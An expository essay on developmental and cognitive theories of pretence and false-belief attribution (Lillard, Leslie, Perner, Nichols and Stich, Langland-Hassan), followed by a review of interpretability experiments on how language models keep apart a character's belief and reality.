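In 1993, Lillard tested what children think pretending is. She told them about Moe, a troll who was hopping like a kangaroo but had never seen one and did not know that kangaroos hop. After the children confirmed that Moe was hopping like a kangaroo and didn't know that kangaroos hop, she asked whether he was pretending to be one.

The right answer is no, because nobody can pretend to be something they know nothing about. Four-year-olds gave this answer 26% of the time, averaged over 23 experiments in several laboratories, and five-year-olds gave it 46% of the time, averaged over 11. The five-year-olds were not guessing, since each child heard four such stories and tended to give the same answer to all four.

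Most four-year-olds seem to think that pretending to be a kangaroo means acting like one. The children in these studies usually also took a false-belief task, and they passed at the normal rate for their age. Many of them therefore understood the mind's role in believing before its role in pretending. If children first learned about mental representation through pretend play, they should understand its role in pretending first.

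Several psychologists, including German and Leslie, objected that the story gives Moe no reason to hop, so children invent one. Lillard therefore added that Moe was hopping because the pavement was hot and he didn't want to burn his feet. Four-year-olds usually remembered this, but on 87% of trials they still said he was pretending to be a rabbit.

Other changes helped more. About 60% of four-year-olds answered correctly when the story was about the Lion King instead of an ordinary cat. Lillard and Sobel (1999), in *Lion Kings or puppies*, found a similar difference when 24 children sorted cards by whether an activity needed a mind. In 58% of cases, the children said that pretending to be a character such as Batman needed a mind, compared with 43% for something ordinary such as a puppy. They may realise that a made-up character exists only because someone imagines it.

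The Moe results count against the view that young children understand pretence as mental representation. Leslie says he never held this view. He has replaced "metarepresentation" with "M-representation" and denies that young children understand representations as such. A child could have the concept PRETEND, and apply it correctly to her mother, without understanding that pretending to be a kangaroo requires knowing about kangaroos. This is a fair reply, but it makes Leslie's claim much weaker than many readers of his 1987 article took it to be.

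Success on the Moe task rises by only about 15 percentage points a year between the ages of four and eight. This is a problem for Perner's account as well, because if children gain a general understanding of representation at about four, they should apply it to pretence straight away.

### What infants expect

Leslie's explanation of the gap would be much stronger if infants could attribute false beliefs. Onishi and Baillargeon's study of 15-month-olds suggested that they can, but Victoria Southgate and colleagues thought the infants might only have regarded the person they were watching as ignorant. In 2007 Southgate's team recorded where 25-month-olds looked before a person reached for a ball. The toddlers looked towards the box where she wrongly believed it was. A puppet had already removed the ball altogether, so its real location could not have drawn their eyes.

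Even if these findings are sound, infants might not be attributing beliefs. Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants might instead follow a rule about behaviour, for example that people look for things where they last saw them. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes another widely cited proposal, that infants "register" another person's belief without representing it. Registering would let an infant track what someone has seen, but would fail when the belief interacts with that person's other mental states.

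The findings have also replicated poorly. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, used a task based on Onishi and Baillargeon's and tested more than two and a half times as many infants as they had. The infants' looking times suggested they had no definite expectation about where a person with a false belief would reach.

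A different task produced better results. An experimenter left a toy tiger in one box, and a colleague moved it to another while she was away. She came back and tugged at the first box, which was locked. Of 94 infants aged about 18 months, 63% went to the other box, where the tiger was. But an infant could do this knowing only that she was unaware of the move. Powell and colleagues did not test whether infants would behave differently towards someone who had seen the move.

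Southgate's experiment has also failed to replicate. Kampis and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, concluded that the procedure doesn't reliably get two-year-olds to predict an action, so it can't show what they understand about belief. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, lists four other failed replications. She also cites a review of 65 published and unpublished studies, in which failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes.

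*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, with 521 toddlers and 703 adults. Supporters and critics of the infant findings designed it together, and Baillargeon is a co-author. They started with the difference between knowing and not knowing, which is simpler than false belief. In a cartoon, one character chased another through a tunnel with two exits. The character being chased hid in a box near one exit and then moved to a box near the other. The chaser either saw all this or was away.

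Adults looked more at the exit near the hiding place when the chaser knew where to go, but toddlers looked at it more when the chaser did not know. The share of toddlers' looking that went to that exit was about ten percentage points higher in that case, according to the full manuscript, which Zimmer reprints. Nobody predicted this, and the researchers call the toddlers' results inconclusive. An odd result on one measure doesn't show that toddlers lack the concept of belief, but the infant studies no longer give Leslie much support.

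In infants, someone else's view may even replace their own, an error that nobody made in the 1985 study with Sally's marble. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* used pupil widening as a sign of surprise. When another person had a false belief about where an object was, nine-month-olds seemed to remember the object where that person thought it was, while eighteen-month-olds remembered its real location. The evidence for the older group comes from a period of less than a second and disappears when the data are averaged over the full five seconds. If the result holds up, infants are sensitive to other people's views before they can keep those views separate from their own.

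### Mental files

In later work, Perner asks what a child's mind must store to represent a belief. Perner, Huemer and Leahy (2015), in *Mental files and belief*, start from the idea that people keep a *mental file* on each object they think about. A person's *regular file* on a cup, for example, has the label "cup" and a list of information, such as "red" and "on the table". To keep track of Anna's belief that the cup is blue, the person opens a *vicarious file* on the same cup, indexed to Anna, and writes "blue" on it.

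A *vertical link* joins the two files. It records that both are about the same cup but restricts the flow of information between them, so Anna's "blue" can't change the person's own "red". The link gives Perner's older idea a mechanism, because the person can compare Anna's file with their own and find hers wrong about the real cup. Perner and colleagues think children become able to link files at around four.

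One object can also have two regular files. If a ball is also a rattle, a person has a "ball" file and a "rattle" file. A *horizontal link* between them makes everything on one available from the other. Perner and colleagues assume that children who have just begun to pass false-belief tasks copy both files for another person but forget to copy the link.

This predicts a strange dip in performance as children get older. Suppose a puppet called Susi knows that the ball is a rattle, and hears that "the rattle" is moving from box 1 to box 2. The child updates Susi's "rattle" file but, without the link, leaves the location in her "ball" file as box 1. The child should then say that Susi will look for the ball in box 1, even though Susi knows everything that the child knows. Younger children have no vicarious files and answer from their own, so they should get it right. Performance should therefore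 fall when children start to pass false-belief tasks and recover at around six, when they can also work out what someone thinks she knows.

Perner and colleagues tested 51 children aged three and a half to seven. With Susi watching, the experimenter put the ball in box 1, took it out to show that it was also a rattle, and put it back. He then hid it in his hands, shook it, told Susi that he had a rattle, and moved it to box 2. Only 20% of the 24 children in the middle group correctly said that Susi would look for the ball in box 2. At least 80% of them were right when he called it "a thing that rattles", which adds information to the "ball" file instead of opening a new one.

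A second sample showed the same fall and recovery. The proportion correct was 83% among children who failed the false-belief task, 24% among those who had begun to pass it and 80% among the most advanced. The first group had only six children and the last only five, so their percentages are rough.

Limits on performance can't easily explain the fall. Susi's belief is true and matches the child's own, so a child who attributed her own belief by default would answer correctly. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the children took "a rattle" to mean some other object, but the same children could say where the ball really was, although they too had heard only that a rattle had moved. The experiment is good evidence for a missing link between Susi's two files, but weaker evidence on whether a child with a vicarious file understands that its contents are a belief.

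### Separate contents without belief

If Anna were only pretending that the red cup is blue, a vicarious file could hold "blue" in the same way, with the same link to the real cup, so neither the file nor the link records whether she believes the cup is blue or is pretending.

Perner (1994) had raised a similar problem for *simulation*, the theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* uses the example of Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and hears that Maria is Italian. Anyone can suppose these two things, conclude that Maria likes pasta and attribute the conclusion to Sven. The same steps would work if Sven merely *wished* that all Italians liked pasta and that Maria were Italian, because they depend only on the contents and not on his attitude to them.

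Imagining a content from someone's point of view also leaves open what their attitude to it is. A person who says "Dewey won the election" on Smith's behalf might be simulating Smith's belief or Smith's pretence. They have to decide which before they begin, so they need some grasp of the difference.

A system could therefore store "blue" for Anna, keep it apart from its own "red" and reason from it correctly without representing it as something Anna believes. A test would have to compare a case where Anna believes the cup is blue with one where she is only pretending it is. She will call it blue in both cases, but when she really needs the cup, she will walk past the red one only if she believes the cup is blue.

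## Nichols and Stich's boxes: the same content in different functional roles

A mental file with "blue" written on it looks the same whether Anna believes that the cup is blue or is only pretending. The same problem arises with a person's own thoughts. Someone who believes that the cup is full and someone who pretends it is may both represent *the cup is full*, so that content can't be what distinguishes them. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich look for the difference in how the mind uses the representation.

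### What a box is

Nichols and Stich start from the familiar distinction between beliefs and desires. Perception and inference produce beliefs. Some desires, such as the desire for a drink, come from systems that monitor the body. Others come from *practical reasoning*, in which a person works out what to do from what they want and believe. If someone wants tea and believes the kettle is in the kitchen, practical reasoning produces a desire to go to the kitchen.

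On this view, a person believes that Socrates was an Athenian if their mind contains a representation with that content and uses it as a belief. In shorthand, the representation is in their *Belief Box*. If they want it to be sunny tomorrow, the representation *It will be sunny tomorrow* is in their *Desire Box*.

The boxes stand for functional roles, not places in the brain. Representations in the same box share a set of causes and effects that other representations lack. They need not be near one another, and they can differ in other ways. Similarly, a family can have a holiday fund without keeping any cash in a separate jar, as long as they treat some of their savings as holiday money and don't spend it on groceries.

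### A tea party, step by step

To explain pretence, Nichols and Stich add a *Possible World Box*, a workspace where the mind describes how things would be if some assumption were true. The person need not believe the assumption or want it to be true.

Suppose a child joins in Leslie's pretend tea party, with two empty cups, one of them green. The game begins when *We are going to have a tea party* enters her Possible World Box. Very little follows from that premise alone. To work out what happens next, she needs the knowledge of cups, teapots and liquids that is already in her Belief Box. As a first approximation, her mind copies all her beliefs into the Possible World Box.

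One of those beliefs is that the green cup is empty. Once the experimenter pretends to fill it, the workspace would contain a contradiction. A component called the *UpDater* prevents this by changing or removing any copied belief that conflicts with the pretence. Nichols and Stich think the same component updates our ordinary beliefs when we learn something new. Stich recalls walking into his doctor's office and hearing that President Kennedy was dead, which forced him to revise a large number of beliefs at once. In pretend play, the UpDater treats the premise as if it were new information. Explaining how it finds the right beliefs to change is a notoriously hard problem, which Nichols and Stich don't claim to have solved.

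The experimenter now turns the green cup over. This event goes into the workspace too, and the child's ordinary inference mechanism adds *The green cup is empty*. The same mechanism can work in both boxes because pretence and belief share a *code*. A representation has the same meaning in both boxes and gets that meaning in the same way. *The cup is full* therefore has the same logical form in both, and any mechanism that takes input from both boxes will treat it the same way.

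Nichols and Stich asked ten college students to act out pretend scenes. In one, a "cashier" in a fast-food restaurant charged $4.85, took $20 in play money and handed back $15.15, so arithmetic worked as usual inside the game. Students who pretended that a banana was a telephone denied that they were pretending telephones could be peeled or eaten. This suggests that the workspace contains *This is a telephone*, where "this" refers to the banana without representing its other properties, much as in Leslie's anchoring.

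Inference can't explain everything that happens in a pretend game. In a pretend scene at a fancy restaurant, a diner asked for a sharper knife for his lamb chops. The waiter brought him a two-handed Japanese sword and later accidentally beheaded the diner's companion with it. Nothing in the premise or in anyone's knowledge of restaurants implied this. Nichols and Stich attribute such choices to a *Script Elaborator*, but they have no detailed account of how it works.

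So far the child has only imagined a tea party. She acts because she has a real desire to behave roughly as she would if the tea party were real. To satisfy this desire, she needs to know how she would behave, and she learns this from the workspace as conditionals, such as *If he had filled both cups and turned the green one over, the green one would be empty*. These conditionals go into her Belief Box because she really believes them.

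Attributing a pretend desire to her instead, such as pretend thirst, has two problems. If pretend hunger worked like real hunger, children would eat their mud pies, and people can also pretend to be dead cats, which don't want anything. A real desire to act a part can compete with a person's other desires. One student, pretending there was a burglar in the basement, touched the 9-1-1 buttons on a real telephone without pressing them because she didn't want the police to come.

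### What keeps the tea out of the Belief Box

The child doesn't end up believing that the green cup was full, because *The green cup is full* was only ever in the Possible World Box. Some information does pass into the Belief Box, including her memory of what she pretended and the conditionals that guide her play.

Nichols and Stich contrast this with a proposal by Robert Gordon and John Barker, in which the pretender adds the premise to their existing store of beliefs. Taken literally, this would make the student believe there was a burglar in the basement while also believing the basement was empty. Gordon and Barker could avoid this by marking the premise so that the mind doesn't treat it as a belief. But the marked representations would then have different causes and effects from beliefs, which is all that being in a separate box means.

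Leslie's quotation marks also count as a box in this sense. Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, call the two devices notational variants. A mind could implement a box by marking each representation in it or by storing those representations separately.

This makes the existence of the box hard to refute. Saying that pretence has a different role from belief comes close to restating the fact that people don't believe what they pretend. The claim that a single code and a single inference mechanism serve both boxes is easier to refute.

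### Where a belief about Anna's belief goes

The theory treats beliefs about mental states as ordinary beliefs. A thirsty person has *I drink some water* in the Desire Box, which makes them reach for the glass. If they also realise what they want, they have *I want to drink some water* in the Belief Box, which lets them say so. Someone who knows the cup's colour and Anna's mistake about it has both *The cup is red* and *Anna believes that the cup is blue* in the Belief Box. These don't conflict, because *The cup is blue* occurs there only as part of the second representation.

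The theory therefore gives pretence a separate functional role, but embeds attributed beliefs within a person's own beliefs. In *Mindreading*, Nichols and Stich (2003) argue that people also use the machinery of pretence, including the Possible World Box, to understand others. To predict Anna's behaviour, a person might put *The cup is blue* into the Possible World Box, let the UpDater remove *The cup is red*, and work out that anyone who wanted this cup would ask for the blue one. They would then store the result in the Belief Box as a belief about Anna. People also draw on stored information about how minds work. Nichols and Stich think that knowing one's own mind depends on separate mechanisms.

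The workspace's contents can't determine whether Anna believes something or is only pretending, because the description would be the same in either case. Perner raised this problem for simulation, and adding a box doesn't solve it. Something else has to determine Anna's attitude before the person stores a conclusion about her.

Nichols and Stich suggest a way to check whether pretence and attribution share a workspace. An experimenter could ask Mary to pretend that trees are conscious, then ask her what someone who thinks trees are conscious would believe. If the workspace is shared, her answers should match. A match would be weak evidence, though, since she could get both answers from the same general knowledge.

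### Pretending without the concept PRETEND

Leslie's formula of agent, attitude and quoted content includes the concept PRETEND. Nichols and Stich keep the quoted content but leave out the concept. On their theory, a child can pretend without having the concept of pretending, just as she can want a drink without having the concept of wanting.

Leslie had pointed out that pretence resembles reports of belief, since both can involve things that don't exist. Nichols and Stich reply that attitudes themselves can involve such things, whether or not anyone reports them. For example, a child can want to meet Santa Claus. If the resemblance showed that pretending takes the form *I PRETEND "this cup contains tea"*, then believing should take the form *I BELIEVE this cup contains tea*, and no creature could have beliefs without a concept of belief, a conclusion Leslie rejects.

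Another difficulty is where to put *I PRETEND "this banana is a telephone"*. In the Belief Box it wouldn't make the child do anything, because beliefs don't motivate action by themselves. In the Desire Box it would make her want to pretend, but she would also need a belief about how to do it, presumably that she should behave as if the banana were a telephone. Nichols and Stich wanted to use this idea of behaving as if something were so in place of PRETEND.

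If autistic children have trouble with both pretence and false belief, the cause could just as easily be damage to a shared workspace as damage to Leslie's decoupling, so evidence from autism doesn't decide between the two explanations.

### How a child knows that her mother is pretending

A theory of pretence also has to explain how a toddler makes sense of her mother talking to a banana. Nichols and Stich thought the child only has to notice that her mother's behaviour would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone, and need not attribute any state of mind to her mother.

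Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, object that this description fits too many kinds of behavior. A mother who mistakes an apple-shaped candle for an apple and bites it is behaving appropriately for an apple, but she isn't pretending. She also isn't pretending when she draws with charcoal, though she behaves much as she would if it were a crayon. Stich and Tarzia point out that the problem is worse, because people who act on true beliefs also behave in ways that fit those beliefs, so almost anything anyone does could count as pretending.

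The description also leaves out obvious cases of pretence. A child who pretends that a pencil is a car pushes it across the table and says "vroom", but if the pencil were a car, she would get in and sit still. Friedman and Leslie can say that she pretends of the pencil that it is a car, and of the noise that it comes from the car.

People often signal pretence with smiles, knowing looks and exaggerated movements, but these signals don't make the original description correct. A mother who pretends to draw with a stone may wave it about without touching the paper, which is a less appropriate way to use a crayon. A subtler problem is that quarantine would stop the child from concluding that bananas are telephones, but might not stop her from concluding that people ought to treat them as telephones, just as she learns that charcoal is for drawing by watching people draw with it.

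Stich and Tarzia concede that the original account fails, and instead compare pretence to a game played in front of a television. The player must make something happen in the room that noticeably resembles the clip on the screen. If the clip shows a fire engine racing down a street, the player can run across the room wailing like a siren or push a toy truck along the floor. An onlooker understands this by comparing the room with the screen, without thinking about the player's mind. Someone pretending copies what is in their Possible World Box instead of what is on a screen.

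The onlooker can't see into that box and has to build a matching description in their own. Suppose a father announces in a strange, loud voice that he is sleepy and gives an enormous yawn. His daughter can tell from his manner that a game has started, and it draws her attention to sleepiness. She tries *Daddy is very sleepy* as a premise and finds that his behaviour resembles what she imagines. The mother with the candle gives no such signals, so her mistake doesn't look like a game. The pencil is no longer a problem either, because the scene only has to resemble a noisy car going by, no matter who makes the noise.

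Evidence on which signals toddlers use only partly fits this reply. Liao and Gendler (2011), in *Pretense and imagination*, report that 18-month-olds can tell pretend actions from real ones by behaviour alone. The toddlers seem to rely on where the other person looks and for how long. Sound effects and unusually fast, slow or repeated movements help older children and adults, but not 18-month-olds. A toddler might infer from a long look that a game has begun, but could learn little from it about what the game is.

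Liao and Gendler also describe work by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues in which two- and three-year-olds distinguished pretending to do something from trying and failing to do it, apparently by recognising the person's intention. Recognising that intention requires less than having the concept PRETEND, but more than the onlooker in front of the television needs.

Stich and Tarzia then demand an explanation from Leslie in turn. A mother with a banana could hold it to her ear and greet Daddy, point it and say "Bang!", hide it under her sweater, or drive it across the table. Only the first would be pretending that the banana is a telephone. Friedman and Leslie say that a child can have the concept PRETEND while knowing very little about pretending, so the concept can't explain how the mother chooses what to do or how her daughter understands it. Stich and Tarzia call this kind of explanation "concept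 magic".

The criticism is fair, and the Possible World Box better explains the mother's choice because it would contain a description of what people do with telephones. It explains the daughter's side less well. Stich and Tarzia say that the child's mind starts trying out premises once it detects a game, but not how it finds a good one among so many. They also accept that Leslie's side could borrow their ideas. A theory with both the Possible World Box and PRETEND would answer much of their complaint, but the two sides would still disagree about whether the child attributes an attitude to her mother.

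### Beliefs and desires alone

Langland-Hassan, in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*, wants to do without the Possible World Box as well as PRETEND. On this *single attitude* theory, imagining is a way of using beliefs. To imagine that the cup is full is to judge, from general knowledge, what would be likely if it were full. Applied to Leslie's tea party, the theory goes roughly as follows:

1. The experimenter sets out cups with knowing looks and exaggerated movements. The child believes that he is starting a game in which they act as if they were at a tea party, and she wants to play.
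2. He makes a pouring motion over both cups. She believes that if he had poured tea into them they would be full, so she should act as if they are.
3. He turns the green cup over. She knows that liquid spills out of overturned cups. She infers that if he had filled both cups and turned the green one over, it would now be empty and the other would be full.
4. He asks which cup is full. She wants to keep playing, so she points to the other cup.

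The child gives the right answer without thinking *The other cup is full* on its own. Those words occur only inside longer thoughts, after "if" or "act as if", much as "the cup is blue" occurs inside "Anna believes that the cup is blue". The child believes each of the longer thoughts, and none of them conflicts with her belief that both cups are empty, so she has no need to quarantine anything.

Langland-Hassan also argues that the Possible World Box is "needless or useless". It contains only the premise and copies of the person's beliefs. If those beliefs include what happens when someone overturns a full cup, the child can use them without copying them. If they don't, copying them into another box won't help.

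This shows that the box adds no information, but it could still make reasoning easier, as scratch paper does. The tea party is a very short game. In step 3, the child reasons from "we are acting as if the cups are full" almost as she would from "the cups are full". In a longer game, she would build up many such thoughts and reason from them together, while keeping the results out of her plans for the real cups. If her mind handles these thoughts in a special way, they are in a box by Nichols and Stich's definition. Langland-Hassan could answer that they are ordinary beliefs about a game and need no special handling. The disagreement is then about whether the mind drops the "as if" while it reasons or carries it through every step, and the children's correct answers don't show which it does.

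Emotions might be a better test. Nichols and Stich quote a conversation between two four-year-olds, one of whom, Abe, refuses to pretend that a monster is coming because it would be "too scary". They also cite a study by David Buss and colleagues in which men's heart rates rose when they imagined their partner having sex with someone else. If imagination and belief share a code, the emotional system can respond to *A monster is coming* in either box. It is less clear why anybody should be frightened by merely believing that a monster would be frightening if one came. Langland-Hassan leaves emotion and autism for later work. Stich and Tarzia doubt that the single attitude theory can explain why autistic people have difficulty with both pretence and understanding minds.

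### When the boxes leak

People don't keep their own beliefs perfectly separate from the ones they attribute to others. Their own knowledge can distort their judgement of someone else's view (*egocentric interference*), and someone else's view can distort their own judgement (*altercentric interference*).

The Possible World Box offers a simple explanation of egocentric errors. It starts with the person's own beliefs, so if the UpDater fails to remove *The cup is red*, the person will expect Anna to ask for the red cup. WBA, the stroke patient whom Samson and colleagues tested, fits this explanation. He did well when he didn't know where the object was, and so had no belief of his own to remove.

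Pretence seems to suffer less from this interference. Nichols and Stich describe an experiment in which Alison Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter asked three- and four-year-olds about their own earlier pretences and false beliefs. Children of both ages performed at ceiling on the pretences, but most of the three-year-olds could not report their earlier false beliefs. If current knowledge blocked recall of anything that contradicted it, they should have had trouble with both. The boxes suggest a possible explanation. When a child discovers that a crayon box contains sweets, the UpDater replaces her old belief, but the discovery doesn't require any change to her record of what she pretended.

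Altercentric interference is harder for the theory to explain, because a belief that someone attributes to Anna should stay embedded and not affect their own belief. The pupil study suggested that nine-month-olds remembered an object as being where another person wrongly thought it was. If that result holds up, young infants may store as a plain fact what another person seems to see, before they are able to embed it in a belief about that person.

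Fiction can also change what adults believe. Liao and Gendler describe an experiment by Melanie Green in which participants read a first-person story about a gay man who encounters homophobia when he returns to his old college fraternity. Readers who felt more absorbed in the story agreed more strongly that people in real fraternities are homophobic, even after Green controlled for their earlier attitudes and experiences. This is a correlation, so absorption may not have caused the agreement. When Deborah Prentice and colleagues put false claims into a story, such as the claim that sunlight is good for the skin, readers became more inclined to believe them. In other research, a story shifted beliefs as much when it was labelled a television drama as when it was labelled news. Liao and Gendler give the direction of these effects but not their size.

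One explanation is that people believe information by default and seldom make the extra effort to reject it while enjoying a story. On that view, false claims in fiction go straight into the Belief Box, which is hard to reconcile with an architecture in which imagined content starts out in a separate box. But readers may also assume that a realistic story gets its background facts right, and learn from it as they would from any other source. Their false beliefs would then come from a mistaken inference, not from imagined content passing into the Belief Box. The stories in these experiments were all realistic, and Liao and Gendler note that people don't come to believe in dragons by reading about them.

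The influence can extend to what people plan to do. Cornelia Pechmann and Chuan-Fong Shih found that films that portrayed smoking positively tended to increase young people's intention to smoke. An anti-smoking message shown before the film cancelled the effect.

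## How transformers mark whose belief a value belongs to

Leslie, Perner, and Nichols and Stich had to infer their proposed mechanisms from children's behaviour, but experimenters can look for counterparts inside a language model and alter them.

### What decoupling would look like in a network

To mark whose belief is whose, a model needs more than both "blue" and "red" somewhere in its activations. Leslie made the same point about children in 1987. A child who pretends that a red car is yellow has two representations of the car. If both describe it literally, they contradict each other, and nothing determines which one she should act on.

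His solution has four features that an experimenter could look for in a network:

- All contents are in one code, so "blue" is the same representation in Anna's belief as in a plain fact.
- Something marks the content as Anna's belief, and an experimenter can change this mark without changing the colour.
- The mark affects what the model does. If later layers ignored it, it couldn't keep anything apart.
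- Conclusions keep the mark of their premises, just as the wet table stayed inside the tea party.

Nichols and Stich's Possible World Box would also use a single code and keep conclusions within the pretend game. But it doesn't need a mark on each item, because a mind could store its contents separately from beliefs.

### Decoding two perspectives

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found early evidence that language models represent separate perspectives in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. They gave Mistral-7B each story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token. They then trained two linear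 probes on each head, one to predict whether the statement was true from an all-knowing reader's perspective and one to predict whether Noor would believe it.

Many heads encoded the reader's view. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's view, but probes on a small group in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Whether Noor believes the statement depends on both which milk it names and whether she saw the swap, and neither fact alone predicts the answer. A linear probe can't compute that combination from two separate signals, so these heads must already have combined them to some extent.

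To test whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues added a fixed vector to the outputs of the best heads while the model answered questions. A vector for "the protagonist believes this" had no useful effect. A vector for "the protagonist believes this and the reader doesn't" raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66%, but lowered it from 95% to 85% on stories in which the protagonist saw what happened. Random vectors left accuracy on false-belief stories at 33%.

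In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74% but lowered true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%. The share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The method seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to attribute outdated beliefs to people, without making it better at tracking who had seen what.

The probes show that the model has information about both perspectives. They can't show how it separates them, because the direction that worked combines Noor's view with the fact that it differs from the reader's. The model might store "oat milk" with a mark for Noor, or it might store both milks in the same way and work out which one to report when the question comes. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still cites the probes as showing that the model keeps the two perspectives separate.

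### One slot for both colours

Steele and colleagues looked for the colour and the perspective separately. In the main text they used, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. One of three unfinished sentences follows: "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". They call the two perspectives, Anna's belief and reality, *frames*.

They put the two clauses in random order so that a model couldn't pass by repeating the last colour it had read. Models not trained to follow instructions tended to repeat that colour when asked about reality. They gave these models a few worked examples before the text, with different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, so that the models couldn't copy a rule tied to particular words. The three main models then answered 90% to 98% of questions about Anna correctly and 97% to 100% of those about reality.

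Steele and colleagues next used distributed alignment search on the activations at the token that carries the colour, and found a small slice that controls answers about Anna. They then used the same slice, with no further training, on questions about reality.

The slice had 95% of its usual effect there in Qwen2.5-14B and 89% in Mistral-7B. If it had contained a mark for "Anna's belief", it should have had little effect. OLMo-2-7B's figure was 87%, averaged over this test and the reverse one, with training on reality and testing on belief. A random slice had almost no effect. The result held at five depths in a smaller Qwen model, and when the texts described materials instead of colours.

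Steele and colleagues call this part of the activations a *value slot*. It encodes "blue" the same way no matter who thinks the cup is blue, so it meets the condition of a single code. Leslie, and Nichols and Stich, would expect this.

The slot doesn't indicate whether a value belongs to Anna's belief or to reality, but a mark with that information could still be present alongside it. In one model, the probe that Steele and colleagues trained at the colour word always classified the word correctly as one or the other.

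The model probably needs some way to mark whose belief each colour belongs to, though. To answer a question about Anna, its attention heads have to fetch "blue" and not "red", which they can do only if the places holding the two colours differ in something besides the colour. The heads may use the information that the probe found to choose between them, or nothing in the model may use it. Steele and colleagues haven't tested how the heads choose.

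### Changing whose colour the model reports

The mark that they did find to have an effect is at the other end, in the last token of the question. Here is how they tested it, with the cup as the example:

1. The model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. The cup is". Left alone, it usually answers "red".
2. The model separately reads a text about a belief that concerns another object and another colour. Ben might believe that a bowl is green, for instance.
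3. The experimenters copy a small slice of the activations from this second text into the last token of the question about the cup.
4. If the slice carries a colour, the model will now answer "green". If it carries only the instruction to report what somebody believes, the model will answer "blue".

The model answered with the believed colour every time and never with the colour from the second text. In the reverse test, a slice from a text about how things really are changed the answer to "Anna thinks the cup is" from the believed colour to the true one, again in every case. Each model had 90 test items.

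Steele and colleagues call such a slice a *router*, because it selects which frame's value the model reads out. It meets the condition that an experimenter can change the mark without changing the colour. In the one model where they tested this, a router trained on sentences with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

Steele and colleagues found two routers, one for belief and one for reality, rather than a single switch with two positions. When they used either router's directions for the other's job, they got at most 20% of the proper effect in the main runs. This reached 28% across additional Qwen runs, just under the 30% limit they had set before testing the other model families, and was zero in Mistral. The two routers' directions are also nearly perpendicular, whereas two positions of one switch would lie along the same line.

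Each of these texts has only one believer, so the experiments can't separate the agent, Anna, from the attitude, believing. Leslie (1994) proposed a structure with separate places for the agent, the attitude, the object and the description, as in *mother PRETENDS of the banana that "it is a telephone"*. The value slot would supply part of the description. The router covers agent and attitude together, and might mean "what Anna believes", "what somebody believes" or just "what the other sentence says". Texts with two characters who hold different beliefs would help to separate these meanings. None of the texts compares believing with pretending, so Perner's question about whether the system represents Anna's "blue" as a belief remains open.

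### Deleting a router

Steele and colleagues also removed each router from ordinary runs, with nothing put in its place.

| Model | Question | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | What Anna believes | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | What is real | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | What Anna believes | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | What is real | 77% | 2% |

Deleting the wrong router or a random slice of the same size made little difference. The Qwen results are less impressive because that model was often wrong before any deletion, but both models show the same pattern.

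Without the belief router, the models tended to give the real colour when asked about Anna, which is the mistake three-year-olds make about Sally. Without the reality router, they tended to give the colour Anna believed it was when asked for the real one. None of the 61 children in the 1985 study made this second mistake.

### Found or fitted

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how distributed alignment search can find a subspace that changes the model's answer when patched but plays no part in its normal computation.

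Suppose that activations differ between texts A and B along a direction *d*, but nothing later in the network reads *d*. Suppose also that another direction, *m*, could change the answer but has the same value in both texts. The search may settle on a direction halfway between the two, v = (d + m)/√2. If *a* stands for the activations, copying the value along *v* from text A into text B changes the activations by

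½ [d · (a_A − a_B)] (d + m).

The difference along *d*, which has no effect of its own, now produces a change along *m*, and the answer flips through a pathway that was inactive until the experimenter intervened. Makelov and colleagues found an example of this in a real language model. They argue that it is less likely to happen with swaps in the residual stream, which is where Steele and colleagues made theirs.

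The deletion test also helps, because removing an idle pathway should change nothing, but it isn't conclusive. Removing *v* is different from removing *m*, because subtracting whatever lies along *v* also shifts the activations along *m*. A deletion can therefore, in principle, disturb the same idle pathway as a swap. Deleting a random slice doesn't rule this out, because a random slice is unlikely to line up with such a pathway. The value slot has even less support, because Steele and colleagues report deletions only for the routers.

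A more general form of the objection concerns how flexible the search is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) looked for a simple algorithm inside language models using a flexible non-linear map instead of a rotation. The test sentences were ones such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The swaps worked perfectly even in untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, they came close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

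Steele and colleagues kept to linear maps for this reason. They also rely on effects they hadn't trained for, especially the slot's transfer from belief questions to reality questions. These effects make it unlikely that they merely fitted each set of answers separately, but an artificial pathway that pushed the model towards a colour might also affect both kinds of question.

There is direct evidence that the router swaps are somewhat unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that the model produces by itself. They illustrate this with points that lie within a circle of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is √2 r from the centre.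 Such an activation is harmless if later layers treat it like its neighbours, but it can also trigger processing that ordinary inputs never would.

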